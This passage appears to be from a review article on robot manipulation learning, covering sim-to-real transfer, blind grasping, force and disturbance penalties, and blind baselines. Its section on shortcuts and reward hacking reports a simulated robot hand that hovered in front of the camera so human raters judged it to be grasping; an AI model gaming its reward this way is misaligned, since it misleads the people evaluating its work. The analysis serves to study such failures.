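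$$P_{\text{sim}}(o \mid s) \neq P_{\text{real}}(o \mid s), \qquad P_{\text{sim}}(s' \mid s, a) \neq P_{\text{real}}(s' \mid s, a)$$

In the first, the same state produces different readings in simulation and on hardware. This is a serious problem for images, which depend on lighting, materials and the lens. It hardly affects joint angles, since 0.45 radians is the same angle on a simulated arm and a real one. For this reason, *Proprioception-Anchored Cross-Modal Pretraining for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Contact-Rich Assembly* (2026) uses joint readings as a common reference between the two.

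In the second, the same action leads to a different state, and a blind policy has no protection against that. To prepare for this, Bronars and colleagues measured the real arm's friction and damping to use in their simulator, and varied the plate's friction across a sixteenfold range during training.

Some of the gap remained. In 30 further trials, the team applied the stage classifier to the real arm after fitting it only in simulation. It recognised 62% of the moments when the peg was inside the hole, compared with 100% in simulation from the same starting positions. The policy still succeeded in 24 of the 30 trials. The team didn't run a visual policy on the arm, so the case that joint sensing transfers better than images rests on the reasoning above.

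A force sensor may help. *InsertAnything* (2026) reports that a policy with force feedback, trained in simulation on a single hexagonal part, succeeded in 95.0% of trials across eight new insertion tasks on real hardware. The tasks and starting conditions were different, so the gap between 95% and 73% doesn't measure what the sensor adds.

### A blind hand on an arm that knows where to go

In assembly, the gripper already holds the part, but picking up an object without the snap grasp requires finding stable places for the fingers. *See to Reach, Feel to Grasp* (Alexiev, Lin and colleagues, 2026) splits this job between an arm that uses the object's location and a five-fingered hand that works without it.

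The arm's controller steers the palm to the object and signals the hand to start. The hand policy receives the angles and tracking residuals of the hand's 20 joints over the last five steps, about 0.4 seconds. It outputs new joint targets and a grasp score between 0 and 1. When the score rises above an upper threshold, the arm lifts. If the score then falls below a lower threshold, the arm goes back down and the hand tries again.

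The reward gave points for finger contact, height and holding the object near a goal above the table. Lifting too early lost some of these points and waiting too long delayed them, so training produced a score that reflected whether the hand was ready to lift, even though nobody had labelled grasps as stable or unstable.

The team tested the hand in simulation, allowing 30 seconds for each object:

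| Method | Training objects (78) | New objects (3,028) | Object moved during the attempt | Object outside the training area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind hand | 96% | 95% | 92% | 90% |
| Blind hand, lifting on a timer | 73% | 82% | 75% | 70% |
| Visual policy for arm and hand | 98% | 97% | 8% | 15% |
| Scripted closing of the fingers | 31% | 39% | 15% | 30% |

The visual policy received a point cloud, a set of 3D points on the object's surface. It did slightly better than the blind system when the object stayed still in the usual area. When the object moved, the visual policy received an updated point cloud but succeeded in only 8% of attempts, because it had trained only on stationary objects. In the blind system, the arm controller went to the new position. The hand's inputs didn't include position, so the move didn't make them unfamiliar. Training the visual policy on moving objects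 might close much of this gap. The 92% is therefore better evidence for dividing the work between arm and hand than for leaving out the camera.

Alexiev and colleagues also tested how much the tracking residual helps with objects, a comparison missing from the humanoid experiments. With joint angles alone, the hand succeeded with 91% of the training objects, and adding the residual raised this to 96%. The choice of command from which the residual was measured mattered more. The hand's low-level controller limits how fast the fingers move, so the command it sends to the motors lags behind the policy's target. When the team measured the residual from the policy's target instead of the motor command, success fell to 60%. Measured this way, a finger moving freely but slowly would have had a large residual, much like one that had hit something.

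On a real robot, the same hand policy picked up all 29 objects the team tried. They present this as a demonstration of variety and didn't run repeated trials, so the result doesn't establish a success rate.

### Why imitation worked for grasping

The hand policy learned by imitating a privileged teacher that received the object's position and data on which parts of the hand were touching something. The same method failed when Bhatt and colleagues tried it on tasks where the robot first had to find the object.

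Imitation succeeded even more clearly in *Why Look at It at All?* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), this time in repeated trials on a real robot. The three-fingered gripper has nine joints and a one-axis force sensor in each fingertip. The student policy receives the 12 readings from these joints and sensors over the last 1.5 seconds. Its teacher received 95 numbers, including the object's position and speed. The team collected 89,500 successful grasps from the teacher in simulation and trained the student to predict the teacher's actions.

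The student succeeded in 98.3% of trials with 18 real objects, 12 of them unlike the training shapes, including a wine glass and a T-shirt. All its failures were with a 21 cm mustard bottle, about twice as long as the longest training object. A policy that learned by reinforcement learning from the 12 numbers alone succeeded in 37.2%. Lee and colleagues don't say whether that policy also had 1.5 seconds of history, so a shorter memory may explain part of the gap.

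Imitation probably succeeded here because the student didn't have to search. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) calls a teacher "inimitable" when the student, lacking the teacher's extra information, can learn only an average of the teacher's actions, as in the football task. In the gripper's training, the object was always within 3 cm of the centre along each axis. A box 8 cm wide extends 4 cm to either side of its own centre, so fingers that close around the middle of the gripper will still touch it. The average action is therefore good enough to make contact, which the student can use to work out how to adjust.

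Song and colleagues have a measure for how much a student is missing, which they call decodability error. In terms of the student's belief $b_t(s)$, it is

$$\varepsilon_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\,1 - \max_s b_t(s)\,\right]$$

This is the average chance that the best guess at the true state is wrong. If a ball is equally likely to be in any of ten places, the error is 0.9, and it stays high until the robot acts to find the ball. But when fingers close on an object that is already between them, the error falls during an ordinary grasp. The five-fingered hand has the same advantage, because its arm has already located the object.

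The teacher's reward also matters. Lee and colleagues gave their teacher extra reward for touching the object with all three fingertips at once, which produces force readings that the student can use. On six familiar shapes, a student whose teacher lacked this reward succeeded in 23.3% of trials. The full method scored 100%, but it also selected the best demonstrations. Without that selection, a student whose teacher had the contact reward scored 81.7%, so the reward accounts for most of the difference.

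Blind grasping on real hardware doesn't always go this well. In *Blind Dexterous Grasping via Real2Sim2Real Tactile Policy Learning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a four-fingered hand with joint sensing and 44 on-off touch signals. The hand succeeded in 16 of 50 trials with objects from its simulated training and 11 of 50 with new ones. In simulation, the success rate was 51.8%.

The task was difficult partly because even on-off touch signals differ between simulation and hardware. Simulated contacts initially began an average of 426 milliseconds too early or too late, and calibration reduced this to 96 milliseconds. Many failures also occurred when the hand touched the object in places without sensors, or didn't find a stable grip in time. The hands, objects and starting positions all differed from those of Lee and colleagues, so it's unclear which difference accounts for the gap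 between 27% and 98.3%.

None of these hardware success rates is for a task like Pick, where the target is among other objects. Alexiev and colleagues demonstrated picking from clutter with a camera guiding the arm, but didn't report a success rate for it. Lee and colleagues trained and tested with one object at a time, and suggest that a camera might be needed to guide the gripper to a particular object among several.

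## How should a reward price force, damage and time?

The success rates so far measure whether a robot got its object, but not what it did to everything around it. *Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation* (Ni, Ehsani and colleagues, 2021) measured both. Its simulated robot had a depth camera and had to drive through a kitchen, pick up an object with a magnet on its arm and carry it to a given place. With objects it had never trained on, the robot succeeded in 82.7% of episodes, but it succeeded without displacing anything else in only 35.5%. In one successful episode, it delivered a pot to the dining table but pushed a coffee maker and a toaster off the counter.

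The Pick task has the same gap. An arm can knock over many of the objects on the counter and still succeed, as long as its total contact force stays under the threshold.

### A penalty for leaving things out of place

Ni and colleagues use "disturbance" for the displacement of objects that the task didn't require the robot to move. They added a penalty for it to the ordinary reward $r_t$:

$$r'_t = r_t + \lambda\,(d_{t-1} - d_t)$$

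Here $d_t$ is the sum of the non-target objects' distances from their starting positions, and $\lambda$ is the disturbance penalty, 15 points per metre.

If the robot pushes a jar 20 cm aside to reach a mug, it loses 3 points. If it later pushes the jar back, $d_t$ falls and it regains them. As with the progress terms in Pick, the intermediate distances cancel, so without discounting the total penalty is $\lambda d_T$, which depends only on the displacement that remains at the end. With the team's discount factor of 0.99, 3 points regained 20 steps later are worth 2.45, so moving the jar temporarily leaves a net penalty of about half a point. The trained robots learned to move things and put them back, and did so in about 5% of episodes.

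Cancelling the penalty when the robot puts an object back assumes that this undoes the harm. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey, points out that many contact failures are irreversible. A robot that cracks a mug and returns it to its place receives almost no penalty. It also receives none for hitting a wall or squashing a tomato without moving it. Ni and colleagues chose displacement anyway, partly because a simulator can compute it with less work than contact force, and partly because a robot with a camera can see it.

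### Why the penalty should come later

The penalty worked only when the team added it to a robot that could already do the task. Each of these robots trained for 45 million steps, and the figures are averages over five runs:

| Reward | Success | Success without disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance penalty | 82.7% | 35.5% |
| Penalty from the start | 18.0% | 10.5% |
| Penalty after 20 million steps | 80.1% | 46.5% |

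With the penalty from the start, most runs failed almost completely. The robots in those runs usually picked up the target, which earned a bonus, then ended the episode about seven steps later, before they could knock anything over on the way to the goal. (The task has an action for declaring the job done.)

A made-up example shows why stopping scored higher than carrying on. Suppose delivery is worth 10 points and a clumsy trip displaces other objects by 50 cm in total, for a penalty of 7.5 points. A beginner that delivers the object 5% of the time averages 0.5 − 7.5 = −7 points by carrying on, so it does better to quit. A robot that delivers it 80% of the time averages 8 − 7.5 = 0.5 points, so it carries on, and it scores more if it learns to be careful.

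Ni and colleagues also trained some robots to predict whether each action would disturb something. Those robots still stopped early when the penalty applied from the start, and they succeeded in 1.4% of episodes. Szot and colleagues also applied their force penalty from the start, but their arms learned to pick things up, probably because the penalty was small. It could remove at most 5 of the 57 points available for a typical trip.

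Fragile objects cause the same problem. *Sim-to-Real Gentle Manipulation of Deformable and Fragile Objects* (Ikemura, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trained an arm with a depth camera to pick up tofu. The simulator subtracted points for stress inside the tofu, which the policy never received as an input. The arm picked up the tofu in 90% of episodes when trained without this penalty, but when the penalty applied from the start of training, it learned not to touch the tofu and never picked it up.

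Two changes fixed this. When the arm first learned on a rigid block, then switched to soft tofu with the penalty, it succeeded in 90% of episodes. When it trained with the penalty and learned partly from 20 human demonstrations, it succeeded in 97%, and the highest stress was 46% lower than with neither. Demonstrations alone lowered the highest stress by 27%, so adding the penalty reduced it further.

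The team then tested the policies on a real arm with a foam block soaked in water. The policy without these measures squeezed out 42% of the water, and the one with demonstrations and the penalty squeezed out 10%. Both lifted the block in all ten trials.

Some tasks require contact, so a contact penalty may need exceptions. *HydroShear* (2026), which trains robots to fit parts together, fine-tunes a policy that already works with a contact penalty that is reduced when the peg is centred. *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement* penalizes a robot for collisions while it opens a fridge, but not for contact between its hand and the fridge.

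### The other tools

Designers can discourage damage and delay in several ways, and they usually combine them:

| Tool | What it favours | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Force penalty at each step | Lighter contact | The robot avoids necessary contact, or treats force as a cheap way to save time |
| Cap on the force penalty | Stable training despite occasional hard hits | Hitting harder costs nothing extra above the cap |
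| Force threshold that ends the episode | A total below the limit | The robot can use up the whole allowance, and training loses the rest of the attempt |
| Cost per step | Speed | The robot takes rougher routes or ends the episode early |
| Disturbance penalty | Leaving other objects in place | It misses damage that moves nothing |
| Hard constraint | Staying within a budget for force or damage | A tight budget can prevent learning |
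| Risk-sensitive objective | Fewer very bad episodes | It adds no protection for anything the reward leaves out |

*Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement* kept the form of the Pick reward but changed the amounts. Progress earns 4 points per metre instead of 20, while each newton of contact still subtracts 0.001 points, so force is penalized five times as heavily relative to progress. In 2021, 1 cm of progress made up for 200 newtons of contact in a step, and in the 2022 version it makes up for 40.

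If the "max" printed in both formulas should be "min", the cap on the penalty fell from 1 point to 0.2, so the penalty now stops growing at 200 newtons instead of 1,000. Ikemura and colleagues instead squared the stress in their penalty, so doubling the stress quadruples the penalty. They also gave most of the weight to the most stressed tenth of the tofu, because a pinch at one corner can tear it while barely changing the average stress.

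The 2022 project's penalty is only 0.002 points per step, or 0.4 points over 200 steps, compared with 2.5 points for success. If the discount factor was 0.99, each step of delay lost about 30 times as many points through discounting alone as through this penalty when the hand was near a target 0.8 m from rest. The penalty would matter mainly when the robot had little reward left to earn.

Gentler behavior can also make a robot more successful. The same project tested a collision penalty for the robot's driving between picking and placing. In unfamiliar apartment layouts, with arms that worked from a fixed base, the penalty raised the average completion rate of long household tasks from 31.1% to 44.6%. A robot that bumps into fewer things is less likely to disrupt its later steps, for instance by accidentally closing the fridge before it has put the food in.

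### What a force total hides

Shukla and colleagues kept the 5,000-newton limit for picking, set 7,500 for placing, and added one of 10,000 for opening and closing doors and drawers. How much pushing these limits allow depends on how often the simulator adds up the force. If it does so 30 times a second, as in Habitat 2.0, a steady 50-newton push reaches 5,000 newtons in 3.3 seconds. At the 20 steps a second that is standard in Shukla and colleagues' simulator, the same push takes 5 seconds to reach the limit, so the robot can push for 50% longer.

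Shukla and colleagues also checked their policies against a lower limit of 1,400 newtons in total, a figure they take from industrial safety standards. Performance on picking and placing fell by 5% to 20%, depending on the task. But this limit still applies only to the total. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025), a survey, notes that both brief peaks and sustained forces can cause damage, so a safe design needs a limit for each.

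The success rate also depends on when success is measured. In their main score, Shukla and colleagues count an episode as a success if the robot meets the conditions at any moment, and they separately record whether it exceeded the force limit afterwards. One policy picked up an apple in 66.7% of episodes in unfamiliar apartments, but in 40.3% of all episodes it succeeded and then exceeded the limit. Only 26.3% still counted as successes at the end. Exceeding the limit after success is less serious in a long task, where the robot moves on as soon as it succeeds, but the 66.7% figure alone would give a poor idea of how gently the arm behaves.

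The labels can also shape behaviour without a new reward. Shukla and colleagues trained a policy to imitate only demonstrations in which the robot set an object down near its goal instead of dropping it from farther away. The policy still dropped objects sometimes, but it placed them about three times as often. A policy trained only on drops dropped objects about twice as often as it placed them.

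### Hard limits

A penalty lets the robot trade damage for other rewards. A constraint is meant to rule that trade out. Ni and colleagues tried PPO-Lagrangian, a standard method that adjusts the price of disturbance during training:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,J_C)$$

$J_C$ is the average discounted disturbance beyond the permitted amount, and $\eta$ controls how quickly the penalty weight changes. The weight rises when the robot exceeds the permitted amount and falls when it stays below it.

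Ni and colleagues set the allowed displacement to zero. Displacement can't be negative, so $J_C$ can't be either, and the penalty weight can never fall. A policy that knocks things over early in training keeps raising the weight, and the surest way to stop this is to touch nothing. With a starting weight of 1, the robots succeeded in 30.8% of episodes, and in 15.2% they succeeded without disturbing anything. With a starting weight of 15, they never succeeded.

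This is weak evidence against constraints in general. PPO-Lagrangian ran for all 45 million steps without a penalty-free first stage, so the comparison with the delayed penalty changes both the method and the timing. A fairer test would start from a trained robot and allow a little disturbance.

The more recent *Closed-form Action Projection for Constrained World Model Planning in Robotics* (2026) does use budgets above zero. It tests constrained methods on pegs, gears and nuts with force limits of 5 and 10 newtons. Each method's budget is 18% of the excess force that an ordinary PPO policy produced. For pegs at the 5-newton limit, this is 0.44 newton-seconds, or about a tenth of a second at 5 newtons over the limit. Contact below the limit uses none of the budget, which suits a robot that has to feel its way.

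A limit on the average episode can still allow an occasional violent attempt, because many gentle ones offset it. *MDPO* (2026), a method for robot hands, therefore combines limits on the running total with limits that apply in every state.

Other designs enforce the limit outside the learned policy. *SHaRe-RL* (2025) allows large force commands in free space and tightens the limit on contact. Its argument against relying on failed episodes is that excessive force cuts attempts short and skews the data the robot learns from. *ContactRL* (2025) caps speed according to the energy a collision would release. For a hand with an effective mass of 2 kg, a limit of 0.1 joules would mean a top speed of

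$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{2E}{m}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.1}{2}} \approx 0.32\ \text{m/s}$$

A speed cap would work for a blind arm, though it would slow the arm in open space too. The *SHaRe-RL* limit needs a force measurement, which the Habitat policy doesn't have. Very strict filters can stop a robot from doing anything in clutter, which is why the designs described in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* permit gentle nudging.

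The right force limit depends on the object, since an arm can safely push much harder on a full soup can than on a wine glass. *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (2026) gives the policy the current force limit as an input, and the policy pushes forward less when the limit is tighter. Without that input, the policy can still complete the task but doesn't adapt enough to meet the tighter limits.

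### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, so a small chance of a disaster counts only in proportion to its probability. Groom, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Manipulation*, trained a simulated Toyota robot to give bad outcomes more weight. Instead of one estimate of future reward, a network predicts $N = 200$ possible totals, $\phi_1$ to $\phi_N$, from worst to best. Training then uses a weighted average:

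$$V_\beta = \sum_{k=1}^{N}\left[g_\beta\!\left(\tfrac{k}{N}\right) - g_\beta\!\left(\tfrac{k-1}{N}\right)\right]\phi_k, \qquad g_\beta(\tau) = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\tau) + \beta\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At $\beta = 0$, all outcomes have equal weight. A positive $\beta$ favours caution, and a negative $\beta$ favours risk.

In the Pick example without discounting, the arm scores 57 points if it succeeds and 16 if it fails just before the pickup. If it fails 10% of the time, the ordinary average is 52.9. The cautious average at $\beta = 1$ gives the worst 10% of outcomes 39% of the weight, which lowers it to 41. Halving the failure rate to 5% adds 2 points to the ordinary average and 5.3 to the cautious one. Under the cautious average, the same gain in safety would therefore justify losing about two and a half times as many points to delay.

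Groom and colleagues trained a privileged teacher this way and distilled it into a policy that uses a depth camera. An operator can change the policy's $\beta$ while the robot runs. The researchers tested different settings on a cube near the limit of the robot's reach, which made it difficult to pick up. Cautious settings improved the average of the worst 20% of runs. Risk-seeking settings had a higher overall average but more variable results, because the robot grasped sooner and sometimes badly.

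The method's effects weakened at the extremes, $\beta = \pm 1$. A stricter version, which averages only a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes, failed to learn the pick at all. All the tests were in simulation, with a single cube on the table. More fundamentally, changing the weights can't add a penalty that the reward doesn't contain. The pick reward penalizes base collisions and losing the cube, but not knocking over other objects. In a cluttered scene, even the most cautious setting would give the robot no direct reason to avoid a glass.

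### The glass that a blind arm doesn't feel

The Habitat reward barely protects a glass either. Take an empty one that weighs 200 g, 12 cm tall and 7 cm wide. It tips when the push at the rim outweighs its tendency to settle back on its base:

$$F = \frac{2\ \text{N} \times 3.5\ \text{cm}}{12\ \text{cm}} \approx 0.6\ \text{N}$$

At top speed, the hand pushes the glass past its tipping point in about five steps, which adds 3 newtons to the running total. Even if the first knock adds another 20 newtons, the total is still under half a percent of the force threshold, and the force penalty is about 0.02 points. With a discount factor of 0.99, one step of delay near the target reduces the reward by about 0.3 points, so the arm could topple a dozen glasses and lose less reward than it would by arriving one step later.

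A disturbance penalty would change this. The middle of the glass moves about 10 cm as it falls, even if the glass doesn't roll. If the penalty were 20 points per metre, the same rate at which Pick rewards progress, the robot would lose 2 points for knocking the glass over, nearly as much as for seven steps of delay.

But a blind arm would have trouble acting on that penalty. In the earlier elbow example, a force of 0.6 newtons at the hand shifts the joint by only 0.006 radians, about a quarter of the residual from ordinary movement through empty space. The glass could tip over before the joint readings showed anything unusual. The arm also couldn't easily recover the penalty by putting the glass back, because it has no record of where the glass stood.

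Unlike a blind arm, Ni and colleagues' robots could look for things they might hit. The best of them almost always began an episode by tilting the camera down for a better view. In one comparison on validation scenes, extra camera and arm movements made almost no difference before the penalty was added, but afterwards they raised success without disturbance from 26.2% to 29.7%.

A blind arm could respond to a disturbance penalty only with habits that are safer on average, such as a higher path or an earlier grasp. To test how much these habits help, researchers could train the blind Pick policy further with the penalty and count the objects it displaces before and after. Szot and colleagues report no such count. If the arm became gentler and still succeeded nearly as often, the 78% success rate would be more relevant to a real kitchen. If it stopped reaching into the clutter, a better reward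 wouldn't be enough, and the arm would need a camera or a sense of touch.

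## Is feeling the way a shortcut, a reward hack or a sound solution?

An arm that reaches its target by bumping gently through clutter may have found a good way to do the job, or only a way to score well. Researchers call the second a shortcut or a reward hack, depending on how it happens. The value of the blind Pick policy's 78% outside the simulator depends on whether either label fits the policy.

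### Good surprises and bad ones

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under different conditions in which the intended solution would still work. In its toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons using pictures in which stars appear only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only in the other two corners. The network learns the corners and ignores the shapes, so its accuracy drops to chance when the shapes move. Animals take shortcuts too. Rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, which they can barely see, were actually smelling the paint.

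A reward hack is a way of earning high reward that defeats the designer's purpose. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes one involving a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp objects. People chose the better attempt from each pair of short video clips, and an algorithm built a reward from their choices. The hand learned to hover in front of the object so that, from the camera's angle, it appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people estimate depth.

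Geirhos and colleagues treat reward hacking as a form of shortcut learning, but the two require different tests. Changing the conditions reveals a shortcut. The hand's trick failed even under the original conditions, as anyone looking from another angle would have noticed.

Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal version. Let $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect under the reward used in training, and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ the total under a reward that fully captures the designer's purpose. The training reward is hackable if there are two policies for which

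$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_2) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_1) \quad \text{but} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi_2) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi_1)$$

Some surprising solutions are valid. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that was so unconventional that some players thought the operator had made a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *AI Finds A Way*). *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) places such moves and reward hacks at opposite ends of a spectrum and says that there is no objective way to separate them. Go is an easy case because winning is the whole purpose and the rules define it completely, whereas nobody has written such complete rules for fetching a can from a kitchen counter.

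### What the rules of Pick allow

By the published rules, the blind policy is a sound solution. Szot and colleagues define the task as picking up the target "as efficiently as possible without excessive collisions", which leaves room for light contact. They say the force threshold is meant to prevent damage to the robot and its surroundings. In 78% of test episodes, the arm brought back the right object within the time limit and below the force threshold, so it actually held the object, unlike the hand in front of the camera.

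Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacks into those that exploit a flawed reward and those that exploit a loosely constrained environment, such as a bug in a simulator. Szot and colleagues chose the snap grasp deliberately, to leave fine finger control out of the task, so an arm that uses it isn't defeating their purpose. The grasp may still look like a loophole, since no ordinary gripper can take hold of a can from 15 cm away.

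### Cues that a kitchen wouldn't supply

The case for calling the policy a shortcut is stronger. The policy depends on exact target coordinates and on the snap grasp, and a household robot would normally have neither. If the 78% is supposed to show that a blind robot can pick things up in real kitchens, the policy is a shortcut by Geirhos and colleagues' definition.

They add that a good test for shortcuts needs a well-defined intended solution. A test that removed the coordinates altogether would not meet this requirement, because even a sighted policy would have no other information about which object to fetch. Coordinates that are wrong by 5 cm would make a fairer test, since a person could usually identify the right object by looking at the counter.

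For a target that stands alone, this error does no harm. The snap grasp works from 15 cm, so a hand that comes within 10 cm of the reported position is always in range of the real one. In clutter, it matters more. Suppose two cans stand with their centres 8 cm apart, and the hand comes down directly over the reported position. It picks up the wrong can if the error has shifted it more than 4 cm towards the neighbour. If $\theta$ is the angle between the error and the line from the target to its neighbour, this happens when

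$$5\cos\theta > 4$$

or within about 37 degrees on either side of the line. That covers a fifth of all horizontal directions. The blind policy already faces a similar error whenever it pushes the target aside.

A sighted policy could use its images to correct the error, but it may not have learned to. In training, the coordinates were exact at the start of every episode, so it had little need to find the target by looking. Having cameras also doesn't guarantee that a policy uses them well. *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* (2026) reports that policies with both images and joint readings generally did worse than policies with images alone. If the sighted policy made the same mistakes, it would have taken the same shortcut.

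Replacing the snap grasp with a physical gripper would probably hurt the blind policy much more, because it has never had to line up its fingers with an object. That result would count against the 2021 policy but not against blind grasping in general, since the five-fingered hand of Alexiev and colleagues learned to grasp without vision once an arm had brought it to the object.

Geirhos and colleagues also adapt a rule from animal psychology that researchers should not credit a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result. "Feeling its way" is a fairly high-level ability, and a high path over the clutter followed by a long-range grasp could explain much of the 78% without it.

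### Did the reward leave out a purpose?

The policy would count as a reward hack only if it defeated a purpose that the reward left out. The two obvious candidates are working quickly and leaving the surrounding clutter untouched.

Speed is part of the task description, but the reward has no term for it. Suppose the time limit were 100 steps instead of 200. For a target 60 cm away, an arm would need an SCT of at least 0.8 to finish in time. The sighted policies averaged more than that on the single counter, so many of their attempts would still succeed. A blind arm that normally took 150 steps would fail. If retrained under the new limit, it might move faster and hit things harder.

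That would show that the blind policy needed a generous deadline to succeed, but not that it had hacked the reward. Moving slowly led to fewer hard collisions, which the designers wanted, but it did badly on their other stated aim, speed, and discounting probably reduced the reward for it during training.

Clutter is a better candidate for a reward hack. If an empty glass stands beside the target, toppling it loses the arm about 0.02 points on the earlier estimates, while arriving one step sooner gains about 0.3. A route that knocks the glass over to save one step therefore scores about 0.28 points more than a route that goes around it. If the kitchen's owner would deduct 2 points for a toppled glass, the same route is about 1.7 points worse. The Pick reward is then hackable in the formal sense, because it ranks the two routes in the opposite order from the owner.

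But almost every reward is hackable. Skalse and colleagues proved that if all policies are possible, including ones that act partly at random, a training reward is unhackable only in trivial cases, such as when either it or the intended reward never varies. So the hackability of the Pick reward shows very little about what this arm did.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more selective definition that compares the trained policy with an ordinary "base policy", such as typical human driving in a traffic example. The trained policy is a hack if it achieves less true reward than the base policy, even though the training reward correlates with the true reward under the base policy. For Pick, the base policy could be the motion planner with depth images. It succeeded in 72.7% of episodes, so the blind policy does better and isn't a hack if only success matters. If knocking over glasses matters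 too, the planner might do better, because it searches for movements that touch nothing. Nobody has published a count of what either of them knocks over.

If the blind arm does knock over glasses, the fault would lie mainly with the reward, because the sighted policies trained on the same reward also had almost no reason to go around a glass. Cameras alone didn't stop Ni and colleagues' robots from displacing other objects.

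### What a blind score reveals about a benchmark

A blind baseline is a policy that researchers train without vision to find out how much of a benchmark requires vision. If it does surprisingly well, a sighted policy's score may depend little on its cameras.

A blind policy reaches 78% on Pick, so if a robot with a new vision system scores 80%, its cameras may have contributed almost nothing. Only the remaining 22 points can show what vision adds. The closest sighted policy, at 92%, gained 14 of them and had nearly two thirds fewer failures than the blind one. It may also have relied on its cameras in the easier episodes, but its success rate can't show this.

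A blind model did even better by comparison on Embodied Question Answering (EQA), a benchmark in which an agent starts somewhere in a simulated house and has to answer a question such as "What color is the car?" by finding the car. *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (Anand, Belilovsky and colleagues, 2018) tested a model that never entered the house. It averaged numerical representations of the question's words and used a simple classifier to choose an answer.

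*Revisiting EmbodiedQA* (Wu, Jiang and Yang, 2019) lists this blind model's accuracy as 50.3%. Earlier agents that explored the house and looked around scored between 38.7% and 53.6%, depending on the method and the starting distance. Only one of them beat the blind model, and only when it started about a metre from the object.

The blind model did well because all but 6 of the 933 test questions also appeared in the training set, and some answers were much more common than others. Always giving each question's most common answer from the training set scored 48.5%. Relying on common answers is a shortcut because it would fail in a house with unusual furniture.

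Wu and colleagues suggest also measuring how far an agent moves towards the object. Starting about 11 metres away, their agent ended 2.4 metres closer, while the blind model made no progress. Yet their agent answered only 47.3% of the questions correctly from that starting distance, fewer than the blind model. On Pick, completion time and displaced objects could serve as similar extra measures.

Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, ran blind baselines on three benchmarks. As well as EQA, they tested IQUAD, another set of questions about simulated rooms, and Room-to-Room, in which an agent follows written directions through photographs of real homes. Ehsani, Han and colleagues (2021), in *ManipulaTHOR*, included one for a task similar to Pick. Their robot drives to an object in a simulated kitchen, picks it up with a simplified grasp and delivers it to a given place.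 These are the success rates in unfamiliar surroundings, with Pick for comparison:

| Task | Without images | With images | What the blind version still received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 78% | 92% | Joint angles, hand position, target coordinates |
| ManipulaTHOR, picking up | 66.8% | 89.9% | Relative positions of hand, object and goal |
| ManipulaTHOR, whole task | 18.7% | 68.7% | The same |
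| EQA, answers only | 48.8% | 64.0% | The question |
| IQUAD, answers only | 41.7% | 88.3% | The question |
| Room-to-Room, trained on correct routes | 22.1% | 19.6% | Directions, last action, whether the way ahead is blocked |
| Room-to-Room, trained on its own routes | 13.9% | 21.8% | The same |

IQUAD passes the test. It randomises the rooms so that a question alone gives no hint of the answer, and the blind model did no better than chance.

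Blind baselines can mislead, because a blind policy can match a sighted one that trained badly, even if vision would help a lot. In the Room-to-Room results, the blind agent did better than the sighted one when both trained only on correct routes. But the sighted agent was ahead by 8 points when they trained on routes they chose themselves, which took them past more of the scenery. Poor training isn't a serious worry for Pick's sighted policy, which reached 92%.

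ManipulaTHOR supports the suspicion that robots succeed at Pick in large part because they are given coordinates and an easy grasp. With both, its blind robot picked up the object in two thirds of episodes, about as often as a robot with a colour camera (68.3%). Delivering the object was much harder without vision. When the blind robot succeeded, it left everything else undisturbed 55% of the time, compared with 57% for the robot with a depth camera. These rates are surprisingly close, although the blind robot probably succeeded in easier episodes.

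### When touch is enough

A high blind score can mean that touch is enough for the task, which is useful to know if a robot has to work in the dark or handle objects that its own arm hides from the camera. It doesn't always indicate a flaw in the benchmark.

In *Blind Precise Assembly*, the blind policies nearly always succeeded with familiar parts. This shows that a simulated robot can find a hole by feel once the peg is touching the plate. A camera mainly saves time and can barely raise the success rate, so the task would be useless as a benchmark for vision.

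Bhatt and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their humanoid, calling contact signals from the joints a "surprisingly strong baseline" for manipulation. They add that many robots now combine vision with joint sensing, but that researchers rarely isolate what each contributes. Eight years earlier, Thomason and colleagues had recommended that all new work of this kind include baselines with only one type of input.

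A high blind score can be a flaw or a finding, depending on where it comes from and whether the robot would have the same information on the job. The edge of a hole pushes back on a peg in a real factory too, but a bathtub in the next house may not be the usual colour. In Pick, some of what helps a blind policy would carry over to a real robot and some would not. A real arm can feel a shelf, but it can't rely on exact coordinates or a grasp that works from 15 cm away.

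It is also unclear whether the blind Pick policy uses touch much. The scripted arm proposed earlier, which follows a fixed path over the clutter whatever it hits, would be a baseline for touch, just as the blind policy is a baseline for vision. If the scripted arm scored close to 78%, most Pick episodes would require neither touch nor vision.

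## Can a robot with cameras be acting blind?

A robot can have working cameras and still act mainly on its joint positions or a memorised motion. Suppose it learned to pick up a bottle that always stood in roughly the same place. Moving the hand there works whether or not the policy uses its images to find the bottle, so a test with the bottle in its usual place can't show whether it does. The problem appears only when someone moves the bottle and the hand goes to the old spot.

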